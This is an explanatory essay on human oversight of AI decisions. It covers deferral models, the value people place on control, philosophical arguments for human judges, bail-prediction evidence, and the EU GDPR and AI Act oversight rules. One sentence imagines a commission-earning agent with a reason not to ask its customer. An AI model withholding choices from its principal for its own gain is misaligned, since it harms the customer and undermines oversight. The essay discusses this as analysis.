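If the assistant always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running unknown code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The overall average is 1. It rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code at worst fails harmlessly, and she now knows that any code she is asked about is new, so she can refuse it on version 1.0. Even a perfectly rational person who shares all the assistant's goals therefore does better if it sometimes acts without asking her.

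If the assistant could tell her which code it had, she would run only code that suited her system, and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. One side can also safely make every decision if it already knows everything the other does. Between these extremes, giving the person more information or allowing limited communication can make it optimal for the machine to defer *less*. A designer who wants to keep people in control therefore can't assume that every extra explanation will help.

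### Whose idea of a mistake?

All these models assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a loss. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, a program misses 2 cancers and raises 20 false alarms, while a doctor misses 6 cancers and raises 8 false alarms. If all mistakes count equally, the doctor is better, with 14 mistakes to the program's 22. If a missed cancer counts as much as five false alarms, the program is better, with a weighted total of 30 to the doctor's 38. The hospital can't determine who is more accurate until it decides how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

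The off-switch game also assumes that the machine gains only when the person does. An agent that earned its maker a commission on each purchase could have a reason not to ask the customer, even if it knew the customer would make a better decision.

### Does the person stay the same?

The model of overlap and the usual methods for learning to defer treat human skill as fixed, but delegation may change it. Suppose the doctor in the forecasting example lost half her shared clues and half her unshared clues through deskilling. Before the loss, an AI with 12 clues scored 100 alone and 96 with her, where lower is better. After it, the two together would score 101, so the AI would do better alone. A hospital that automated most forecasts because its doctors added little might therefore find a few years later that its doctors no longer improved the forecasts at all.

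People may also respond to a loss of control in ways that reduce accuracy. *Give Me a Choice* (2024) describes a study of loan officers whose main job was to enter data into an AI system and pass on its decisions. They began to manipulate the data to regain some influence over the results. The system's accuracy on correct data would therefore be a poor guide to how well the bank's loans turned out. The same paper cites an experiment on training for assembly work, in which people felt less autonomous and less motivated when software made all the choices than when they helped make them.

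### What people pay to keep control

Finally, the models give no value to making a decision oneself. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured that value experimentally in *The Control Premium*. Participants could bet that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would answer a different one correctly. They also estimated their own and their partner's chances of success. Based on those estimates, participants would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions if they had cared only about money. They did so in 64.9%, and on average were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

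Overconfidence can't explain that gap, because the comparison uses each participant's own estimates. It does explain part of a larger gap reported in an earlier version of the paper, in which participants chose control 20% more often than people with accurate beliefs would have if they cared only about money. About a third of that excess can only come from a preference for control.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) also found that a large majority of participants valued the right to decide beyond what it earned them. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested three possible motives in France and Japan: power, independence from other people, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. The motive matters for AI because participants in Owens and colleagues' experiment who didn't decide for themselves had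 to depend on another person. If people mainly disliked being in someone else's power, they might not mind delegating to a machine, but if they wanted to rely on themselves, they could object to that too.

Surveys suggest that people object less to a machine doing the work than to it having the final say. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 tasks an agent might do for them. They were more willing to automate travel and communication than health care or professional work, and less willing when they expected to lose personal fulfilment. In their own words, many said they wanted an agent to do much of a task while they kept the final say. This fits Parasuraman and colleagues' distinction between choosing an action and carrying it out. But respondents did not have to give up any accuracy to keep the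 final say, so the survey can't show how much they value it.

In the experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI's advice helped people, but the AI alone did better still. As a rough comparison, suppose each correct answer earned a dollar. Someone who worked alone would earn about 25% less than if she left every answer to the AI, which is more than the average participant in Owens and colleagues' experiment would pay for control. If she took the AI's advice but kept the final say, she would lose only about 5%, which many people might gladly pay. If a doctor made the same choice, the loss would be to her patient's health rather than her own earnings.

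## Should some decisions stay with people even if machines are more accurate?

People who give up earnings to keep control of their own decisions lose their own money, but when a judge or doctor keeps control of a decision that a machine would make better, the defendant or patient suffers the consequences. A desire for control can't justify that, so anyone who wants to reserve such decisions for people has to show that a human decision gives the person affected, or society, something worth the extra mistakes.

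### Calculating and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in 1976 that computers should never make certain decisions, however capable they become. Just Tech's summary of his book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains that he distinguished deciding, a calculation that programmers could eventually hand to a computer, from choosing, which takes judgment. Judgment can include things that can't be expressed as numbers, such as emotions. For example, a program could calculate the usual sentence for a burglary from thousands of earlier cases, but a judge makes a choice when showing a particular burglar mercy.

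In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), his answer to a hostile review by another computer scientist, Weizenbaum wrote that he saw no limit to the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. But he thought its intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns, because a computer does not grow up among people. McCarthy could not see what was wrong with psychotherapy by machine if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders, and that a patient with a machine for a therapist would come to see himself as an object. Researchers could test that last prediction by asking such patients how they see themselves.

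In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher Moor (1979) objected that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor can treat people whose culture she does not share, and a computer that never has an infection may be very good at choosing antibiotics. Moor would judge a computer by its record when decisions are clearly right or wrong, as in betting on horses, and would also examine its reasons when they are not, as in grading students. By this test, a computer that gave outstanding legal reasons for its sentencing decisions could be a competent judge. He ruled out only decisions about people's basic goals and values, because people would have no further standard for checking them.

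Moor's reply defeats the claim that computers are bound to decide such cases badly, but it does not answer a defendant who accepts that his sentence is correct and still objects to getting it from a machine.

### Bearing the moral weight

Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that this defendant has a legitimate complaint. She is concerned with decisions where someone already has a duty to the person affected, as a judge has to a defendant and a doctor to a patient. Her argument relies on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that people deserve simply as moral agents. It has roughly five steps:

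1. Judges and doctors owe recognition respect to the people whose lives they decide about.
2. When the stakes are high, showing this respect requires someone to "bear the moral weight", which means endorsing the decision for this particular person while understanding what it will do to his life.
3. Only a moral agent who shares human vulnerability can do this. A judge could lose her own freedom, and a doctor can fall ill.
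4. AI systems are not moral agents of this kind.
5. A decision left to an AI system therefore denies the person the respect he deserves, even if human experts agree that it is correct.

Susienka concludes that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, such as a life sentence or a refusal to pay for life-saving treatment. She leaves the choice of cases to public debate. She also accepts that using AI may sometimes be the best option overall, so this right is not absolute.

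If respecting a defendant requires a judge to bear the weight of the decision, how far she can rely on a more accurate program depends mostly on what bearing that weight involves. She can follow the program and still show respect if she only has to understand its recommendation, endorse it and take responsibility for it. If she has to reach the answer herself, the requirement rules out much more, but it is harder to see what the defendant gains from a worse answer.

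Susienka adds that AI systems judge people by statistics about others, whereas "I deserve a judgment about my case". She says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, which is too strong. A doctor who uses figures from other men to tell the 74-year-old his chance of dying from prostate cancer is not ignoring him. He would have a better complaint if a program left out an important fact about him and nobody was there to notice.

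She also thinks that people who hand over such decisions degrade themselves, because they stop taking responsibility for their society. She quotes the legal scholar Norman Spaulding, who holds that in a free society, stating what the law requires always raises the question of whether to follow it. A judge who has to impose a harsh sentence in person may begin to doubt the law. That doubt matters even to people who care only about correct decisions, because a program can apply a bad law with perfect accuracy.

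### Responsibility and meaningful human control

Another argument for leaving some decisions to people is that someone should answer for a mistake such as a wrongful imprisonment. Nobody can sue a computer, as Moor points out, and the people who built or used it may have known too little to deserve the blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. In debates about autonomous weapons, fear of such gaps led to the principle that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

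*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives two necessary conditions for this principle. The *tracking* condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if either changed. One program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies was detecting the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A bail program would fail in a similar way if it treated a missed hearing as a sign of flight even when the defendant had been in hospital.

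The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to understand that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. Suppose a program's engineers know that it works poorly for teenagers but assume that judges are responsible for how courts use it. The judges accept this responsibility but don't know about the problem. Nobody meets the condition, even if a judge signs every order.

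Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision. Pilots normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency, though a pilot who neglected to check the system beforehand may be responsible if it fails. The argument from responsibility therefore supports better design, training and a clear assignment of duties, but does not show that a person must make the decision. Control also does not guarantee good results, since a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it.

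On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV called for "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight" of every decision about people's lives, their freedom or the use of force (Silverman, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*, 2026). He also told AI researchers that the most urgent task was to identify international institutions that would put ethical principles into practice (Associated Press, *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*, 2026).

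Human oversight is a weaker requirement than Susienka's right to a human decision, since a court could oversee a program that decides most cases by itself. The Pope took a firmer position on lethal autonomous weapons, urging the states due to meet in Geneva in November to move towards banning them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven attribute to the Holy See an earlier and stricter view, that letting a machine control a person's life and death is wrong however advanced the machine is, so greater accuracy would not make it acceptable.

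### What human judges cost defendants

The case against reserving some decisions for people is that worse decisions hurt people. Moor argues that if a computer's diagnoses would save many lives, there is a powerful moral reason to let it decide, even if people would like to decide for themselves. He would also remove people's power to override self-driving cars if overrides caused more accidents.

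*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimates what is at stake in bail decisions. After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law at the time, judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would return to court, so the decision depended on a forecast. The researchers had records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They used some of these records to train a program to predict who would fail to appear, based on facts such as the charge and criminal history. They then tested the program on other records from the set.

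The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Kleinberg and colleagues' 2017 working paper therefore starts with the defendants judges did release. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants the program ranked in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear in court.

The researchers tested whether judges had recognised these risks and accepted them by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, which was possible because cases are assigned to judges almost at random. If judges ranked defendants correctly, a stricter judge would jail the riskiest of the people whom a lenient judge releases. Instead, stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk. Their jailing rate was 13 percentage points higher than that of the most lenient fifth of judges, and they reduced failures to appear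 by 18.7%. If they had followed the program's ranking, they could have achieved the same reduction with a jailing rate only 6.3 points higher.

The researchers then simulated what would happen if the program made every decision, assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. In the simulation, the program could reduce failures to appear by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people in jail, or reduce the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without changing the number of failures to appear. It could do this while also reducing racial disparities.

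On this estimate, if judges had jailed 1,000 people, the program could have jailed about 580 without causing more missed hearings. Defendants in New York spent an average of about two months in jail, and jail also makes conviction more likely and hurts people's job prospects. The program would jail some people whom judges release, but a court could list the defendants whom a judge had jailed and the program would have released. Reserving the decision for judges keeps these defendants in jail, and they might not think the respect of a human decision is worth being jailed for.

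Judges may notice things that the records omit, such as a supportive family in the courtroom, so the defendants they jail could be riskier than those they release with the same record. Kleinberg and colleagues found similar results even under fairly extreme assumptions about such hidden facts, and their comparison of strict and lenient judges does not require guessing what jailed people would have done. They also built a program that predicted each judge's decisions from the recorded facts, and releasing people according to its predictions worked better than the judges' actual decisions. When judges departed from the predictions, they were apparently responding more to irrelevant things, such as their mood or the defendant's appearance, than to useful information.

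Success with one program does not show that others are safe. Susienka cites COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending, which more often wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk. Its owner rejects much of the criticism. The simulation also left out judges, although Kleinberg and colleagues expected courts to use such programs only for advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) observe in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that people often override such recommendations, which could add valuable private information or bring back human mistakes. A court that only showed judges the forecasts might therefore gain much less than the simulation suggests.

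### Does a human decision show respect?

A human decision does not guarantee respect either. If a tired judge with a long list of cases sets bail without looking up, the defendant gets a human decision but no recognition. Weizenbaum himself wrote that many surgeons, after years of seeing patients as objects to cut and sew, come to see them as nothing more. Susienka's argument therefore supports a right to a decision by an attentive person, which is harder to provide than a decision by just any person. A court might be able to give difficult cases more attention if software handled the easy ones.

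An institution can show some respect without having a person make every decision. A court could publish its rule for releasing people, give each defendant reasons, allow appeals and have an official explain the result face to face. Susienka worries that responsibility can become so spread out that nobody feels it. That danger is smaller if the official who explains the result can also reopen the case, because she has a reason to listen when the defendant says the program missed something.

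Another possible compromise is to have a person approve every recommendation. Susienka doubts that people would often override the software, given the pressure to conform. She quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that people in this role can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for systems they only partly control. In the trial of 50 analysts, even people who were free to disagree usually adopted the agent's choice.

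A judge's signature carries moral weight only if she knows what the program leaves out, has time to examine the case and can reject the program's recommendation without being penalised. But if her overrides are worse than the program's decisions, more people will go to jail needlessly or miss their hearings.

### May people choose the machine?

If a court owes the defendant a human decision for his own sake, he should be able to decline it. Susienka would not prevent people from having an AI judge if they want one, for example because they have experienced biased treatment in a country with a history of it. But the defendant needs a real choice. If seeing a human judge meant three more weeks in jail, most defendants would presumably choose the machine, which would not show that they considered its decision respectful. A defendant also cannot waive Susienka's other concern, that citizens will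 stop taking responsibility for their laws, because that affects everyone.

Evidence is mixed on whether people want humans or machines to make decisions. A team led by the University of Turku in Finland ran eight experiments with 5,837 participants on end-of-life decisions, including decisions about patients in a coma. AlphaGalileo's *People accept euthanasia decisions made by AIs less than those made by humans* reports that people were less willing to accept these decisions from AI systems and robots than from doctors. Yet in a 2021 poll that Susienka cites, more than half of Europeans supported replacing some legislators with AI. She suspects this support partly reflects mistrust and social division. Neither finding shows how many extra mistakes people would accept to have a human decide in a hospital or court.

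### Forecasts and verdicts

The case for keeping decisions with people is weakest where accuracy has a clear meaning. Bail decisions in New York depended on a forecast that could be checked later, at least for the defendants whom judges released. In bail cases, a court has to weigh the value of a human decision against months of needless detention. The court could let a program release every defendant it rates as low risk and require a judge to hear the other cases. A judge would then still make every decision to jail someone, and low-risk defendants would not have to wait for a hearing.

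Accuracy is harder to define for a life sentence. Software might forecast whether a murderer will kill again, but no later event can show how much punishment he deserves. A program that perfectly predicted past sentences would also reproduce past injustices. Calling it more accurate than a judge means little until people agree on a standard, and even Moor would not let a computer set society's basic values. It is therefore less clear what is lost by reserving this decision for a person, and the defendant can try to change the judge's mind.

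An insurer deciding whether to refuse a drug must forecast how long it would extend the patient's life and judge whether, say, two more months are worth the price. A doctor who insists on her own forecast when the software's is more accurate may harm the patient. The insurer could use the software's forecast but leave the judgment about value to a person with the power to approve the drug, who would hear the patient's reasons for wanting it and tell him the decision herself.

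## What kind of human overseer does the law assume?

European Union law limits how far organizations can leave important decisions to software, mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and the AI Act of 2024. Both laws rely on a person who can step in between the software and the people it affects. Some provisions need a rational checker, who compares the software's output with the evidence. Others need an independent individual, who makes up her own mind, or a responsible official, who has the authority to change the result and must answer for it.

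### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. When an organization relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

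The word "solely" implies an overseer who acts independently and whose involvement turns an automated decision into a human one. The right to human intervention requires a responsible official who can change the decision, because contesting it would otherwise be pointless.

The same word leaves a loophole, because a bank could have an employee click "confirm" on every refusal and then say that a person had decided. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents from around the world and warned that rules like Article 22 may encourage this kind of rubber-stamping.

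In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the EU narrowed the loophole. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

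The Court disagreed. It held that a "decision" can include the calculation of a score, and that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The score also affected the woman significantly because, according to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. Calculating a score is therefore an automated decision in itself if a lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither company would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing and the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

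Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, comments that it was not obvious that a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. The ruling gives no figure for how often a lender can follow a score before the score counts as the decision.

Green notes that European and British guidance treats a decision as automated if people agree with the software too often. But a loan officer who rejects 97 of 100 applicants with low scores has the same record whether she has stopped thinking or has studied each file and agreed with the score. A rational agent could fail the guidance's test, because if the score were much more accurate than her own judgment, she would nearly always follow it. To pass, she would have to disagree more often than the evidence justified. The bank could get better evidence by having the loan officer record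 her own view of some applications before she sees the score.

### The overseer in the AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. *Article 14*, the European Commission's official text, requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an unofficial guide, explains that Article 26(2) makes the organizations that use a system, called deployers, responsible for the overseers' competence, training, authority and support.

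| Provision | What the overseer needs | Implied model |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(a) | To understand the system's abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions | Rational checker |
| Article 14(4)(b) | To stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output | Rational checker with a known weakness |
| Article 14(4)(c) | To interpret the output correctly | Rational checker |
| Article 14(4)(d) | To be able to ignore, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all | Independent individual |
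| Article 14(4)(e) | To be able to intervene or bring the system to a safe stop | Responsible official |
| Article 14(5) | For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, a second competent person who separately confirms the match | Rational checker and responsible official |
| Article 26(2) | Competence, training, authority and support | Responsible official |

The requirement to interpret the output correctly addresses what Hullman and colleagues call receiver loss. But none of the five items in Article 14(4) concerns information that the overseer has and the system lacks. Without such information, she can't tell which predictions to reject.

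Item (b) is unusual in law because it names a psychological bias. But awareness of the bias is a weak remedy. Green cites research in which people kept over-relying on automated systems even after training and explicit instructions to check them.

The rule for biometric identification requires two people to verify each match separately. This stops one from copying the other, but if both compare the same two photographs, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent sources. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, although police may need it most. Officers in London judged a face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they really were, according to a study that Green cites.

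These duties don't apply yet. An amendment postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products, and explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines first.

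### Do professionals correct a biased system?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals with the final say would correct an AI's discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how much to repay.

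The researchers used the results to train a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, and a "fair" AI, which ignored both. Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair AI's grades and a third saw the generic AI's. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

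Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but some bias remained because people still favoured applicants who matched their own preferences. With the generic AI, they discriminated against Italians and, according to the paper, against women. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), is more cautious about gender. Its results chapter states that the generic AI reduced the existing preference for women and that the AI's grades for gender had only a marginal influence.

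These professionals followed even the AI's strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time, when flipping a coin would have given 50%, and they were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Their independence did not make them good at correcting the AI. They let through some of its bias, added their own, and ignored most of its useful information.

| Task and AI | Average result of the applicants they chose | Result if they had followed the AI |
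|---|---|---|
| Lending, no AI | 109.1 points repaid | – |
| Lending, generic AI | 109.8 | 119.8 |
| Lending, fair AI | 107.2 | 114.9 |
| Hiring, no AI | 59.1 correct sums | – |
| Hiring, generic AI | 59.9 | 64.8 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 59.9 | 61.2 |

The table also shows a conflict between the law's models of the overseer. Following the generic AI would have paid best even though it discriminated, so a rational checker who cared only about her earnings would have followed it. An official responsible for equal treatment should have resisted it. The gains from following it may be exaggerated, because the AI had been trained on the same applicants' results.

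When Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals about the AI afterwards, those who said they had relied on it were no more likely to have followed it than the rest. People also rated the generic AI and the fair AI as equally fair. This is a problem for a law under which overseers are meant to stay aware of their own over-reliance.

The experiment shows that having the final say and a warning is not enough to prevent discrimination. It does not directly test the overseer described in the AI Act, because nobody had trained these professionals to prevent discrimination or made it their job, and their pay depended on something else. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and participants asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. Article 14 lets an overseer override the output but does not specify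 when to do so.

### How oversight can protect a bad system

Green argues that rules requiring human oversight have two flaws. The first is that most people can't do what the rules expect. American judges, for example, often override a program's recommendation to release a defendant, and treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Agencies usually adopt a program because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions.

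This claim is too broad. Green himself cites a study of child-welfare workers in Pennsylvania who overrode many of a program's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI. A poor record of overrides on ordinary cases also doesn't show that people would miss an obvious breakdown.

The second flaw, in Green's view, is that oversight rules make bad systems look acceptable. Lawmakers who believe a person will catch the errors have less reason to ask whether an agency should use the program at all. The agency can then praise the program's accuracy and, when critics object, reply that a person decides. Austria's employment service has advertised the precision of a program that helps determine what support job seekers get, while defending it as merely a "second opinion". Even perfect oversight would not address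 objections to a program's purpose, such as more police surveillance, and good oversight might make such a program harder to oppose.

Oversight also affects who takes the blame. Detroit police arrested a man because of a false match by face recognition software. The companies behind the software and the police chief blamed the officers who had used it, although the chief admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The chief and the companies had far more influence than the officers over whether the police used the software.

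In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for this misplaced blame. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology and of those who designed and managed it, at the expense of the nearest person.

Her main example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the cooling system's water supply, and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. Backup pipes could not replace it because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier. Nothing in the control room showed that these valves were closed, and misleading readings suggested there was too much water, so the operators turned off the emergency pumps. More than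 a third of the uranium core melted.

Newspapers blamed the accident on human error. The operators did make it worse, but the designers had given them a control room that hid information they needed, and the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with clogging and encouraged shortcuts in testing. Elish argues that blaming the operators drew attention away from the designers and managers.

The AI Act offers some protection against overseers becoming responsible officials in name only, because it puts its duties on the companies that make and use a system rather than on the overseer. But an employer could still assign a recruiter to check hundreds of rankings a day and discipline her when a rejected applicant sues.

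### A judge in Wisconsin

American courts have made similar assumptions. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, the program for predicting reoffending, when they sentence people. Judges had to use their own discretion, could not let the score determine the sentence, and had to receive a list of concerns about the program along with the score. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

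Green finds this reasoning circular. A score that never changes a sentence is useless, since it can improve sentences only by changing some of them. The court might reply that a score can be one factor among many without deciding the case. But then the judge has to know how much it influenced her, and people are often poor at judging this. In the trial of 50 analysts, few mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, although it had swayed most of them.

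The Wisconsin court asked whether the judge was free to disagree with the score, while the EU's Court of Justice asked how strongly lenders rely on a score in practice. The European question is better for detecting people who simply follow the score, because a judge or loan officer can be free to disagree and never do so. But answering it requires evidence about many decisions, which a single defendant or borrower would struggle to collect.

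### The case for oversight, and for proof that it works

Defenders of oversight value it for more than catching errors. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links human oversight to fairness, which it takes to include accountability and empathy. A borrower who says her file contains a mistake needs someone who will listen and can correct it. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. A person may also be able to stop a system that has plainly gone wrong, even if she can't improve on its ordinary predictions.

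Article 14 of the AI Act presents human oversight as a protection particularly against risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, so the Act does not rely on overseers alone. This partly answers Green's second objection, but only if regulators enforce those requirements and don't accept an overseer as a substitute.

Green would keep human oversight but make government agencies prove that it works before they use a program. An agency would first have to justify using the program at all, which would rule out uses that violate basic rights. It would then test how people work with the program, first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. If the staff could not do the oversight the agency planned, or the program did not improve their decisions, the agency could not use the program in that way. The public or an elected body would have to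 approve the plan, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology. Once the program was in use, the agency would keep monitoring overrides for problems such as racial bias.

Private employers could run such tests too, by giving recruiters a tool that marks down some applicants unfairly and measuring how often they notice, much as the Joint Research Centre did. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively" but sets no test or pass mark. Regulators could interpret the requirement as a demand for this kind of evidence.

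Gathering proof takes time, and people remain subject to the old way of deciding in the meantime. If Kleinberg and colleagues' estimates for New York are right, a long delay in introducing a better bail program could keep many defendants in jail needlessly. Even after a successful test, overseers may not stay alert for years, so agencies would need the later monitoring as well.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a human overseer for every high-risk system, but Green would sometimes want less human involvement. If a decision requires little discretion and a program has proved trustworthy, he would let the program make it largely alone, because too much intervention could make the results worse. For example, a bank with a very accurate credit-scoring program might serve its customers better if its loan officers stopped confirming every routine result and spent the time on ambiguous applications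 and on people who contest a refusal.
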